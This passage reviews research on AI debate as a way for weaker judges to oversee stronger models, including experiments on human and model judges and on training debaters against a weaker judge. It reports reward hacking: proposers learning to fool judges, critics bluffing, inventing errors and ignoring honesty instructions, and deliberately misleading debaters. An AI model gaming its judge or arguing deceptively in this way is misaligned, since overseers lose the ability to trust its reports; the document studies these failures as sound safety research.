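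The other explanation, which Carro and colleagues suggest tentatively, is that debate may work best when the capability gap between judge and debaters is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Opus 4.5 to benefit, and the small open models may be too weak to evaluate its arguments. Their own results don't fit this explanation well. GPT-5.2 gained the most, even though it is newer and generally stronger than Claude Sonnet 4 and so was probably even closer to Opus 4.5. Human judges, for whom the researchers assume the gap was widest, also gained.

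The small models favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the debater with the true claim went first and 42% when it went second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. Their losses were therefore partly due to the order of the arguments, and provide little evidence about whether a weak judge can follow a stronger model's arguments.

Every model scored higher before the debate than people did after it. Even Qwen2.5 7B, which runs on a good home computer, was right 68% of the time without help. On these questions, asking a small model would produce more correct answers than having a person judge a debate between two large ones. Carro and colleagues did not measure how often Opus 4.5 itself answered correctly, so it is unknown how much accuracy judges lose by not deferring to it.

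### Being out-known and being out-thought

The main limit on all these results is the kind of question they used. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the claims in their study are hard because of their specialised content and do not require several steps of reasoning. The judges would have had no trouble following the argument if they had known the relevant facts.

A debate can still help such a judge if it connects the disputed claim to something the judge already knows. In the debate on supersonic flight, the debater with the true claim points out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, while its opponent insists that nobody had built an aircraft capable of reliable supersonic service. A judge who has heard of Concorde can immediately tell which debater is right. Other pairs of claims offer no such connection, such as the pair in which a European fusion laboratory either produced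 a record 59 megajoules of energy or never produced a fusion reaction.

In such cases, judges may have relied on how convincing each side sounded. If so, as with GPT-4o in George's experiment, their gains could depend on the model arguing less well for claims it believes to be false. Carro and colleagues did not test whether the debaters were equally persuasive on both sides. They told each debater to keep its position consistent, because two truthful debaters might otherwise move towards the same position.

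The experiments with human judges mostly test people who know less than the debaters. They suggest that people can learn something from two better-informed opponents, even without seeing a source. They don't show whether people can judge a dispute when they have all the facts but can't work through the problem themselves. Some model judges in the code and logic experiments accepted the critic's verdict, and it is unknown whether people would do the same.

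A brief search of preprints found no experiment in which people judged debates on GPQA or mathematics problems. Such work may still exist, since the search was short and did not cover debates about code separately. In 2023, Michael and colleagues recommended recruiting skilled people without expertise in the subject, training them to judge how sure they should be, and giving them debates on a wide variety of questions. Carro's participants each judged one debate, with no training or feedback, so their scores may underestimate what practised judges could do.

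## Training debaters against a weaker judge

In most debate experiments, researchers measure how often a judge gives the right verdict on arguments by fixed models. Irving and colleagues proposed using the verdicts as training rewards, which would teach the models to make arguments the judge approves of. A judge who is right 85% of the time at the start may do much worse after the models have trained on thousands of debates.

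In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about a paper of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the opening answer after training, as Irving and colleagues do. A developer who does this cares most about how often that answer is right.

The debaters' solutions can improve even while the judge gets worse. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same problem, and training makes the answers that earn above-average reward more likely. Suppose a harsh judge approves 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It misjudges most correct solutions, but they still earn six times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so the model learns to write more of them. A judge that approves 95% of both looks accurate when most solutions are correct, but the model learns no mathematics from it because correct and wrong solutions earn the same average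 reward. Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate training, likewise argues that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average.

### Reward hacking and how to measure it

Reward hacking happens when a model earns more reward by exploiting faults in the reward instead of doing the task better. When a judge gives the reward, those faults are the judge's errors, and exploiting them is judge hacking.

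In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, limited their reasoning, and rewarded them according to the verdicts of a judge model that had no answer key. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. The wrong answers also fooled models from other families, and a strict panel drawn from three families still accepted 55% of them.

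Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that mistakes in the reward could affect a model's broader behavior as well as its accuracy. For example, a coding model that earns reward by tampering with its tests may learn the general lesson that the ends justify the means. They see preventing such mistakes as debate's main contribution to alignment.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to debate mathematics problems before a weaker judge. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model instead of a person supplies the reward. This 2026 Google DeepMind training study measures hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with an answer key:

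MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP counts the correct solutions the judge approves, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it approves, and FN the correct ones it rejects. Perfect verdicts score 1, verdicts unrelated to the truth score about 0, and verdicts that are always wrong score −1. Each set of invented figures below covers 100 solutions.

| Situation | Correct solutions approved | Wrong solutions rejected | Total approved | Judge accuracy | MCC |
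|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 63 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 72 | 84% | 0.61 |
| The proposer has learned to fool the judge | 68 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 92 | 74% | 0.29 |
| The proposer fools the judge but also solves more problems | 88 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 97 | 89% | 0.14 |
| The critic has learned to fool the judge | 35 of 70 | 29 of 30 | 36 | 64% | 0.45 |

In the third row, the judge is more accurate than at the start, but only because nearly all the solutions are correct. It catches one wrong solution in ten, so its MCC is low. MCC also falls when a judge rejects too many solutions, as in the last row.

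The DeepMind team treat a falling MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking. MCC can also fall because the mix of right and wrong solutions changes, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. This effect is small at the accuracies in their experiment. With the error rates in the first row, a judge's MCC would fall only from 0.62 to 0.59 as the proposer's accuracy rose from 66% to 77%.

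### Selecting winning answers without training

Reinforcement learning is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N in 2026 to preview its effects. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

A best-of-N proposer draws N of these solutions at random and submits the one that does best with the judge. A best-of-N critic uses the critique that leaves the solution with the lowest rating. If the 50 solutions are ranked from worst (r = 1) to best (r = 50), the chance of submitting the one at rank r is

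(r/50)^N − ((r − 1)/50)^N.

The top-ranked solution has a 2% chance of being selected when N is 1, 18% when N is 10 and 33% when N is 20. The researchers could therefore increase the selection pressure on the proposer or the critic separately, without generating new text.

The 2024 nine-dataset study measured the judge's accuracy. Arcadia Alignment instead used the judge's own ratings for selection and measured how often the submitted solution was correct.

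The main results come from 10 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. With no critic, raising N from 1 to 20 made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critique removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Selecting the strongest critiques and rebuttals brought no significant gain over ordinary ones.

Results on another 18 questions were more mixed. On the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the proposer's accuracy rose by 20 points even without a critic, so a weak judge does not always lead to hacking. On formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, a critique helped but a rebuttal lowered accuracy.

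The researchers also let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on code and grid puzzles, which suggests the gains there did not come just from more text. The extra thinking worked better than debate on the proofs.

The finding that stronger critics add nothing is uncertain because there were few questions and the estimates became noisier as the selection became stricter. A stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming problems, typically by finding an input on which the program fails. On another problem, even the strongest critic could not find such an input, and selecting critiques made the results worse.

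One published transcript shows what this selection rewards. A walker moves at random between neighbouring points of a star-shaped network, and a program must give the average number of steps to visit every point. For a centre with two arms of one point each, the program's answer is 6. A weak critique's calculation also gave 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique's calculation gave 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

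Both calculations are wrong. The walker's first step takes it to one end. Each attempt to reach the other end then takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average, so the answer is 5. The stronger critic was right that the program fails on this input but gave the wrong value for the correct output, and the judge accepted it. Selecting for the lowest rating favours a definite counterexample, whether or not the critic's arithmetic is correct.

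According to a follow-up comment under the post, averaging the judge's ratings over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, but picking the most damaging critique added very little, except in programming debates that included a rebuttal.

Best-of-N can't show everything that training would do, because it selects answers to one question at a time and so cannot teach a model a trick that works on every question. The debaters also had no private reasoning, so a critic often raised several false objections before reaching a real one, which made the judge suspicious. The judge had to answer in a single word, but letting it reason about the programming problems changed little.

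### A critic that learns to win with spurious objections

The first experiments that trained debaters hid a text from the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used the same science-fiction stories as Khan and colleagues. As the debaters learned to win, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points. Training a consultant raised the share of verdicts in its favour from 36% to 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate.

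Wells and colleagues (2026) removed the information gap between debaters and judge. Kenton and colleagues discuss this work as the closest to their own. The project is unfinished, and the published account is a research update on a forum. The team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, with a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge.

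The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose during training, ending between that of a model trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic and that of a model trained with the answer key. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, whether or not it contained a mistake. In the longer version of the debate, the critic also spoke last, so the proposer could not reply to its final argument.

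A harsh judge can still help train the proposer, as long as it accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. This may be why the proposer's accuracy kept rising while the judge's verdicts got worse. Each setup had only one training run, so the ranking of the methods is provisional.

The choice of problems makes the rise in accuracy harder to interpret. Qwen3-30B-A3B could already solve most of MATH, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, a few hundred words. The limit lowered the model's starting score, which left room for improvement. But a model that runs out of space on problems it knows how to solve can improve by writing more concisely, so some of the gain may not reflect new skill at mathematics. The limit may also have encouraged bluffing, since finding a real mistake takes more reasoning than claiming there is one.

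### The DeepMind training loop

The 2026 Google DeepMind training study used problems that its model had not mastered. They came from a private collection of problems similar to those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The team trained on half and kept the other half for validation.

The debater was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems on its own. The debater solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge, so the capability gap opened during training.

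Training repeated the following steps.

1. The proposer reads a problem, reasons in private and writes a solution ending in a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times. If it sides with the proposer six times, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.
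4. To compare different ways of playing one role, the training program picks either the solution or the critique and has the model write several versions of it. Everything before that turn stays the same, and each version gets its own verdicts.
5. Training makes the better-rewarded versions more likely. Lessons from both roles change the same model, while the judge stays as it was.

The team used the answer key only to measure the results. They compared debate with two other sources of reward: the same judge reading the solution without a critique, and the answer key itself.

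| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The answer key shows roughly how much the model could gain from a perfect reward. Debate recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

of the difference between the judge alone and the key.

The percentage sounds more impressive than the two-point gain it represents, and it is imprecise. The lower end of the 95% interval for debate is 73.7%, which would reduce the share recovered to 23%. The figures come from three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with the answer key. The team calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

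### What happened after the peak

The team consider the later part of training more important than the peak. With the judge alone, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and MCC declined steadily. With debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. Without an answer key, a developer would not know when to stop training, so a method that holds its best result is more useful than one that reaches it only briefly.

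The models trained against the judge alone came to rely on unjustified shortcuts, claim certainty, and add commentary that imitated other participants in the exchange. About 90% of solutions contained such commentary by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one example, a boss adds letters numbered 1 to 9, in order, to the top of a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and has finished letter 8 by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer noted that any of letters 1 to 7 could still be waiting, counted 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 would be typed first.

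But the secretary may also have typed letter 9 before lunch, or letter 9 may arrive after some of the other letters have been typed. Including these cases gives 704 orders. The judge approved the answer 128, even though its own summary put letter 9 last and the proposer had put it first.

In a debate on another problem, the critic found a step that the judge could verify, as Irving and colleagues would have hoped. The proposer had to minimise the product of two sums that together made 8. It found that one sum could not be smaller than about 3.62, then assumed it could equal this limit. The critic objected, in fewer than 100 words, that a cubic equation would then have only one real root, whereas the problem required three positive ones. The judge compared the coefficients, found that three real roots would require the sum to be exactly 3, and rejected the answer.

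The judge could also resist a bad critique. When a critic claimed that a correct solution to a logarithm problem contradicted itself, the judge worked through the algebra and sided with the proposer.

It is less clear how much of the stability came from the critic. The team used a learning rate four times lower for debate, so each update changed the model less, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. Both differences would slow hacking as well as learning. The three judge-only runs differed only in their random seed, so none tested whether a lower learning rate would have produced the same stability.

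The researchers checked that debate training had not levelled off only because the proposer and critic were still changing in ways that balanced out. To do this, they matched proposers against critics from nearby stages of training. The critic stopped improving after roughly a quarter of the run and the proposer after about 40%, with no sign that they were cycling through strategies. This makes the plateau more convincing but does not replace a slower run without a critic.

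Training on verdicts also carried over to new problems more easily than training on the answer key. Rewards were much higher on the training problems than on the validation problems when debaters trained on the key, and the difference was smaller when they trained with a judge. The team suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, best-of-N misses an important part of the danger, because it cannot select for a trick that works across many problems.

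### Rebuttals and a weaker judge

The team repeated the experiment with a judge that could not reason before answering and had to keep its response under 50 words. These limits made the judge unlikely to solve the problems itself, so it had to rely more on the debaters.

With this judge, training on the solution alone gave the worst results. Adding a critique made MCC more stable and the proposer more accurate, and adding a rebuttal improved both further. With all three turns, the proposer was nearly as accurate as in debates with the normal judge. Preliminary runs with the normal judge had shown no benefit from a rebuttal.

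Elasky and colleagues had left open whether rebuttals, which made no difference at test time, would help in training. The DeepMind results suggest that they can, at least when the judge is too weak to do much of the checking itself.

The debates were poor models of honest argument, though. When arguing before the weakened judge, the critic relied mostly on bluffs, including false claims about what the solution said, and the proposer's rebuttals were also aggressive. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal, and the opening solutions improved. This may be because a reply makes a false objection easier to dismiss, but the team do not claim to know the mechanism.

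They also instructed some proposers to give a convincing wrong answer. These models started with much lower accuracy, but with training they reached a peak similar to that of models with ordinary instructions. The proposers were rewarded for convincing the judge, and solving the problem was apparently easier than inventing a convincing lie. With the weakened judge, their accuracy recovered even when the critic was also instructed to mislead. That critic kept inventing errors, and the judge's verdicts got worse.

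The researchers call this a mild test, because a prompted instruction is easier to override than a deceptive habit learned in training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the theory behind debate requires both sides to try to win. If the models were already misaligned enough to cooperate against the judge, the critic might stay silent about a serious error.

### Limiting the critic

Debate was stable only after the team restricted the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the judge treated length as a sign of quality. Critiques became much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. When every solution loses, correct and wrong ones earn the same reward, so the proposer gets no signal to learn from.

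The team then penalised critiques that exceeded 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The limit did not apply to the proposer's solution or the critic's private reasoning. All three limits gave similar accuracy, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate.

Instructions to be honest had little lasting effect. In most runs, the team instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved like a critic instructed to attack every solution. It received more reward whenever the judge sided against the proposer, so training taught it to ignore its instructions.

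Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to accept a critic that lies, because they discard its arguments after training. They compare the critic to a lawyer who makes the strongest possible case regardless of the truth. They are less happy with the critic they got, which mixed real objections with text in capital letters and demands for a particular verdict. The critic also has a built-in advantage because it can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer must anticipate every attack.

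The word limit makes this advantage manageable, but it also restricts useful criticism. A subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain. If the critic can't explain it, the judge may approve the solution and training will reinforce the error. The team did not measure how often this happened. They conclude that, with current models and protocols, debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

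Another experiment tested whether the critic could learn to tell the judge the truth. The team froze the proposer and used the answer key to train two kinds of critic. One had to label solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned reasonably well. The other had to get the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict, and it improved slowly.

Recognising wrong answers was therefore not the critic's main difficulty. The team suspect that the judge was too stubborn, or that its verdicts were too random to learn from. Their rules may also have made the critic's task harder, because the judge ruled only on whether the final answer was correct. Even after the critic exposes a flaw in the reasoning, the answer might still be right by luck, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself to find out. This removes some of the benefit of reducing a dispute to one small step.

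### Why the training results differ

In the experiments, a critic improved a proposer's answers beyond what the judge achieved alone, with best-of-N on programming problems and with reinforcement learning in both mathematics projects. The results conflict on whether the judge stays reliable.

| | Wells and colleagues | The 2026 Google DeepMind training study |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | MATH, which the debaters had nearly mastered | Harder problems, of which the debaters at first solved about two-thirds |
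| Reasoning | At most 768 tokens | Not artificially shortened |
| Critique | At most 768 tokens | At most 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Proposer's accuracy | Rose | Rose and then stayed near its peak |
| Judge | Rejected more and more correct solutions | Stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the first two rows. Their debaters could still improve at both solving mathematics problems and criticising solutions, so better work could earn more reward. When a proposer is nearly always right, an honest critic has few faults to report, and a critic rewarded only for rejections has more reason to invent them. This explanation is plausible, but neither project varied only the difficulty of the problems.

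The evidence for the limit on critiques is more direct, because the DeepMind team trained with and without it. Without the limit, their critic also learned to win regardless of the truth, so harder problems and capable models were not enough to keep the judge reliable. But their proposer's accuracy collapsed in those runs, while the other team's proposer kept improving, so the critique limit does not explain every difference between the two teams' results.

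The evidence also conflicts on whether the critic needs training. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, a prompted critic worked about as well as one selected for winning. The DeepMind team found that using existing models as fixed critics was no better than having no critic, and concluded that the critic must learn alongside the proposer.

The amount of pressure on the proposer may explain the disagreement. Choosing the best of 20 solutions may not expose a fixed critic's weaknesses, whereas a long training run can. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect strong training against any fixed source of reward to find its flaws eventually. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that trained critics might start to help once the proposer has learned to exploit an untrained one. But DeepMind's runs with fixed critics were preliminary, and the critics were different models from the one in training, so these critics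 may have failed for reasons other than being fixed.

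## Why debate adds little when nothing is hidden

Debate has usually raised the judge's accuracy by a wide margin when a text was hidden from the judge, but results are mixed when nothing is hidden. The same debates made GPT-5.2 more accurate as a judge and Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate. A simple model shows how that can happen.

### A model with two probabilities

The model is an illustration, not a finding from any of the studies. A judge has to choose between two answers. Working alone, she is right with probability a. If she ignores her own view and picks the answer whose argument looks sounder, she is right with probability s. These two kinds of error are independent, so being wrong about the question does not make her more likely to misjudge the arguments.

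When the judge's own answer differs from the one supported by the argument she finds sounder, she has to trust one or the other. If she cannot tell when she is unsure, she can only follow a fixed rule. Her accuracy is a if she always trusts her own answer and s if she always trusts the arguments, so the best she can do is the larger of the two. Debate helps her only if s exceeds a, and it hurts her if she follows the arguments when s is smaller.

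The table shows a judge who is right 60% of the time alone.

| s | Accuracy if she trusts herself | Accuracy if she trusts the arguments | Share of questions on which at least one is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 84% |
| 80% | 60% | 80% | 92% |

In the middle row, the arguments would correct the judge on 24% of the questions and mislead her on another 24%. She gains nothing from the debate because she cannot tell when the arguments are correcting her and when they are misleading her.

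A judge who knows when she is guessing can do better. Suppose she is certain and right on half the questions and guesses on the rest, which gives her 75% alone. If s is 70%, following the arguments everywhere would cost her five points. If she follows them only when she would otherwise guess, she scores 50% + ½ × 70% = 85%. More generally, if she is certain and right on a share c of the questions, debate adds

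(1 − c)(s − ½).

There is slight evidence that people use debates this way. Carro and colleagues split their human judges by how confident they were before reading. The less confident judges gained about four to five points more than the others whichever confidence cutoff the researchers used, but the difference was never statistically significant.

The same experiments allow a rough estimate of s. Suppose a judge follows the arguments on the same fraction f of questions whether her own answer was right or wrong. She then corrects a share fs of her wrong answers and abandons a share f(1 − s) of her right ones, so her accuracy changes by f(s − a). The last column below is calculated from this formula and the published counts.

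| Judge | Accuracy alone (a) | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Implied s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 | 63% |

On these figures, Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy because it followed arguments, which it judged less reliably than the questions themselves. The estimates rest on only 15 to 23 changed answers per judge. GPT-5.2 may also have changed its answer mainly when it was unsure, which would inflate its estimated s, and the counts can't distinguish this from skill at weighing arguments.

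### Why a quotation helps more than a derivation

Hiding a text lowers *a* and gives the debaters an easy way to raise *s*. Without the text, a judge is close to guessing, so almost any reliable evidence helps. A verified quotation is reliable, and the judge needs only ordinary reading skill to see which answer it supports.

An appendix to the 2024 nine-dataset study expresses doubt that people supervising much stronger systems would have a tool for verifying quotations. It also reports that further rounds of debate did not help on the stories, which may mean that the task gives no advantage to a debater who points out an opponent's flaws. If so, the large gains on stories hidden from the judge are weak evidence for the part of debate that has to work when the judge sees everything.

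A step in a physics derivation is harder to check. Suppose a gas expands into an empty chamber without exchanging heat, and the debaters disagree about whether its entropy has risen. One argues that a change in entropy is heat divided by temperature, so with no heat there is no change. The other replies that this formula applies only to reversible processes, and this expansion is irreversible. Both debaters cite textbook rules, so the judge needs to know what makes a process reversible to tell that the second debater is right. A judge who knows that could probably have answered the question without the debate.

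The assumption of independent errors fails here. The same gap in knowledge that makes the judge guess also makes her worse at evaluating the arguments. If s drops to 50% on the questions where she is guessing, the 85% in the earlier example falls back to 75%. Michael and colleagues warned of a similar problem in 2023, that both debaters' best arguments might be too complex for the judge, leaving a stalemate.

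A judge might avoid this by following the logic of an argument without understanding its content. The forum post *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes this as one of the hopes for debate. The logic puzzles in the 2024 study were well suited to this approach, since they consist of little besides logical structure. Yet the researchers read 12 failed debates on those puzzles, and in 11 of them the judge itself made the logical error.

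### Judges who have never practised

The 2024 team suspected that s is low because language models have had little practice at judging debates. Developers choose fine-tuning methods partly by benchmark scores, and benchmarks test models on answering questions, which is also what most users ask them to do.

George's experiment is the best evidence for this explanation, since the GPT-3.5 judge gained from GPT-4o's debates only after training. But training could have raised s or just taught the judge when to prefer the arguments to its own answer, and George did not test which happened.

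Experiments with hidden stories also suggest that judges need training, but they don't show that debate causes the gains seen with trained judges. NYU's Alignment Research Group fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as a judge because the standard version was poorly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence did not match how often it was right. The trained judge became more accurate as the debaters improved, but in these preliminary experiments the group saw the same improvement in baselines without debate's distinctive features.

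Practice clearly can help, but a lack of it cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-5.2, three of the judges in the code and logic experiments, and Carro's human judges all gained without any training in judging.

### Judges too weak, or too close to the debaters

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is moderate. This fits the 2024 study, in which the weakest judge and the judge identical to the debaters both did worse with debate than alone.

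There is fairly good evidence that a judge can be too close to the debaters in ability for debate to help much. When Elasky and colleagues replaced a weak judge with a copy of the debaters' model, debate lost most of its advantage over open consultancy. The theoretical model predicts this if a rises and s does not.

It is less clear that a judge can be too weak. The small models that lost accuracy in Carro's experiments strongly favoured whichever argument came first, and the weakest judge of 2024 seemed confused by long texts. Neither problem shows that a weak judge cannot follow a good argument. Elasky and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their forum post that debate helps only once the judge is above a certain level of ability. In the 2026 Google DeepMind training study, however, a rebuttal helped when the team weakened the judge and made no difference otherwise. These findings may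 be compatible, because the DeepMind team weakened a capable model by stopping it from reasoning at length, and that model may still have understood a short argument better than a small model would.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues found that judges with higher general ability did better at judging debates on TruthfulQA. But more capable judges also answer more of these questions correctly alone, so the gain from debate grows with ability only if accuracy with debate rises faster than accuracy without it.

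### Critics who know no more than the judge

A judge has little reason to listen to a critic who is wrong as often as she is. This explanation fits the code and logic experiments, where only judges with a clearly better critic gained, and the critic's accuracy roughly determined the value of s.

Elasky and colleagues also found that when the critics erred, they mostly approved wrong solutions, especially on the logic puzzles. They seldom invented objections to correct ones, so a judge who copied such a critic would miss some errors but reject few good solutions. This may be why debate reduced wrongful approvals without making the judges too harsh.

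Researchers disagree about how widely this explanation applies. Carro and colleagues think it extends to factual claims and to debates in which each side must defend an assigned answer. Elasky and colleagues say their test does not apply cleanly to such debates. Their caution seems justified because, with assigned answers, one debater is always right, however little either knows, so there is no single critic's verdict to compare with the judge's.

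A better critic is not enough either, because it must also present what it knows in a form the judge will accept. In the 2026 training study, training a critic to recognise wrong answers was easier than training one to persuade the judge of the truth.

### Honest models make poor liars

There is some evidence that models trained to be honest argue badly for wrong answers. Carro and colleagues cite their earlier work, which found that AI debaters were more persuasive when arguing in line with their own beliefs. In the 2026 training study, models told to give a convincing wrong answer sometimes revealed that instruction early in training. One wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." Critics told to mislead the judge often overlooked obvious errors or conceded the point.

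But debaters who lie badly should make debate look better than it is, because a weak defence of the wrong answer raises s. Bad lying therefore cannot explain why the gains are small, and they might be even smaller against a model that lies well.

Honesty could reduce the gains from debate if both debaters drifted towards the same position, which Carro and colleagues' instructions were meant to prevent. The 2024 team recommended repeating these experiments with models trained only to be helpful, to isolate the effect of honesty training, but no one has yet done so.

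### Saturated benchmarks and wrong answer keys

A benchmark is saturated when models already answer nearly everything correctly, which leaves debate little room to improve the judge's accuracy. Under the formula for the judge who knows when she is guessing, with s at 70%, debate adds 10 points if she is certain on half the questions but only 2 if she is certain on nine-tenths, even though she is equally skilled at weighing arguments in both cases.

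Some of the results are probably weak because the judges had little room to improve, as with the Gemini judges in Carro's experiments. Carro and colleagues add that debate may help more when it supplies missing information than when it has to overturn a belief.

Low starting scores have not been enough to produce gains. Khan and colleagues found no gain on GPQA. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* selected questions on which the debater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded less than 60% of the time. A critic often helped, but choosing the most effective critiques added almost nothing. Results were similar on 30 questions picked at random from those the model got right only some of the time. However, adding a critic or a rebuttal brought some scores close to the maximum, which left little room for stronger arguments to show an effect.

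Wrong answer keys cause a different problem. If a share e of the labels on two-option questions is wrong at random, a true gain shrinks to

measured gain = true gain × (1 − 2e).

With 5% of the labels wrong, a 10-point gain would appear as 9 points. The distortion is much greater when researchers look only at a strong model's mistakes. Suppose a model answers 95% of the questions correctly and 5% of the labels are wrong. About 4.75% of its answers are correct but marked wrong, and another 4.75% are wrong and marked wrong, so half of its apparent errors are labeling errors. A critic that accepts one of these correct answers will appear to have missed a mistake, and a judge who agrees with the critic will appear too trusting.

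Selecting hard questions can make this worse, because questions with faulty answer keys look hard. Requiring the model to succeed at least once on each question, as Arcadia Alignment did for its random sample, removes questions whose answer keys match none of the model's solutions.

Elasky and colleagues ran into both problems. Besides BigCodeBench, they abandoned the programming set APPS and the mathematics set Omni-MATH because too many labels were wrong. They found four others saturated: the logic-puzzle sets ZebraLogic and Knights and Knaves, the programming set HumanEval+, and the original ARC-AGI. On BigCodeBench, objections raised in the debates exposed mismatches between the instructions and the tests, and the team used them to begin correcting the dataset. Scoring against the original answer key would have counted some of these objections as mistakes.

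Label errors therefore make some results untrustworthy, including the early BigCodeBench debates. They are a less convincing explanation for the weak results on the 2024 logic puzzles, because a program generated both the puzzles and their answers. No team has scored the same debates before and after correcting the answer key, which would show how much of the gain from debate the errors hid.

### Two options, and too few questions

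Most of the weak results come from questions with two fixed answers, and many of these questions test recall. Debate can add little to a recall question, because the judge either remembers the fact already or may have no way to check what the debaters claim.

The larger gains on code and logic came from solutions a model had written itself, which fits this explanation. But those experiments also used newer models, a critic that was free to agree, and a different baseline. The 2024 arithmetic and logic questions needed little recall, but the researchers tested significance only across all five datasets together. So nobody has isolated the effect of the question format. A direct test would use the same problems, debaters and judge twice, once with two fixed answers and once with the model's own solution.

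Small samples make all these comparisons harder. If debate raises accuracy from 70% to 75%, an experiment needs roughly 1,250 questions per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the gain, assuming the conditions use different questions. For a rise from 70% to 72%, it needs about 8,000 per condition. Asking the same judge the same questions in both conditions reduces these numbers, but many of the experiments were still too small to detect a moderate gain reliably.

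But small samples cannot explain every null result. With close to a thousand programming problems, Elasky and colleagues could rule out gains of more than a few points for the two pairs of models that did not benefit. Small samples also weaken the positive findings. GPT-5.2's gain depends on 15 changed verdicts, and the apparent link between good critics and useful debates depends on five pairs.

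### How researchers read the mixed results

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiments with human debaters, was less encouraged by the 2024 results than the team that produced them. In a recorded talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) called the lack of positive results on questions such as GPQA and MMLU "a little bit disappointing". He said that models "aren't really that great at judging and debating", and that making debate competitive would take the kind of investment that companies already put into RLHF, including a great deal of human feedback, but he did not conclude that debate fails.

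The results from George's trained judges support part of this view. But the view is hard to refute, because anyone can attribute a null result to too little training. It would be easier to test if its supporters predicted how large a gain a given amount of training should produce. The 2026 training study, which found a gain of about two points, is only a partial test, because the team trained the debater at length but never trained the judge or used human feedback.

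That study argues instead that debate's main benefit appears only during training. Before training, a model has not yet learned to exploit its judge, so a critic has less deception to expose. If so, a small gain at that stage would be unsurprising and would not be a reason to expect a small benefit later. This interpretation fits the study's results, in which the judge stayed reliable for longer with a critic. It does not explain why some untrained judges gained a lot of accuracy and others lost some.

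Researchers also disagree about which experiments count as tests of debate. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the proposer, partly because Zachary Kenton, the first author of both DeepMind studies, suggested it. The commenter who called this a "scaffolded grader" (apparently Michael, since their reply addresses him as Julian) argued that research on scalable oversight needs to test opponents who are trying to beat each other. By that standard, the largest gains reported with nothing hidden are not evidence about debate in the original sense. The case for debate depends on s staying high when one debater is trying to lower it.

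## Breaking an argument into steps the judge can check

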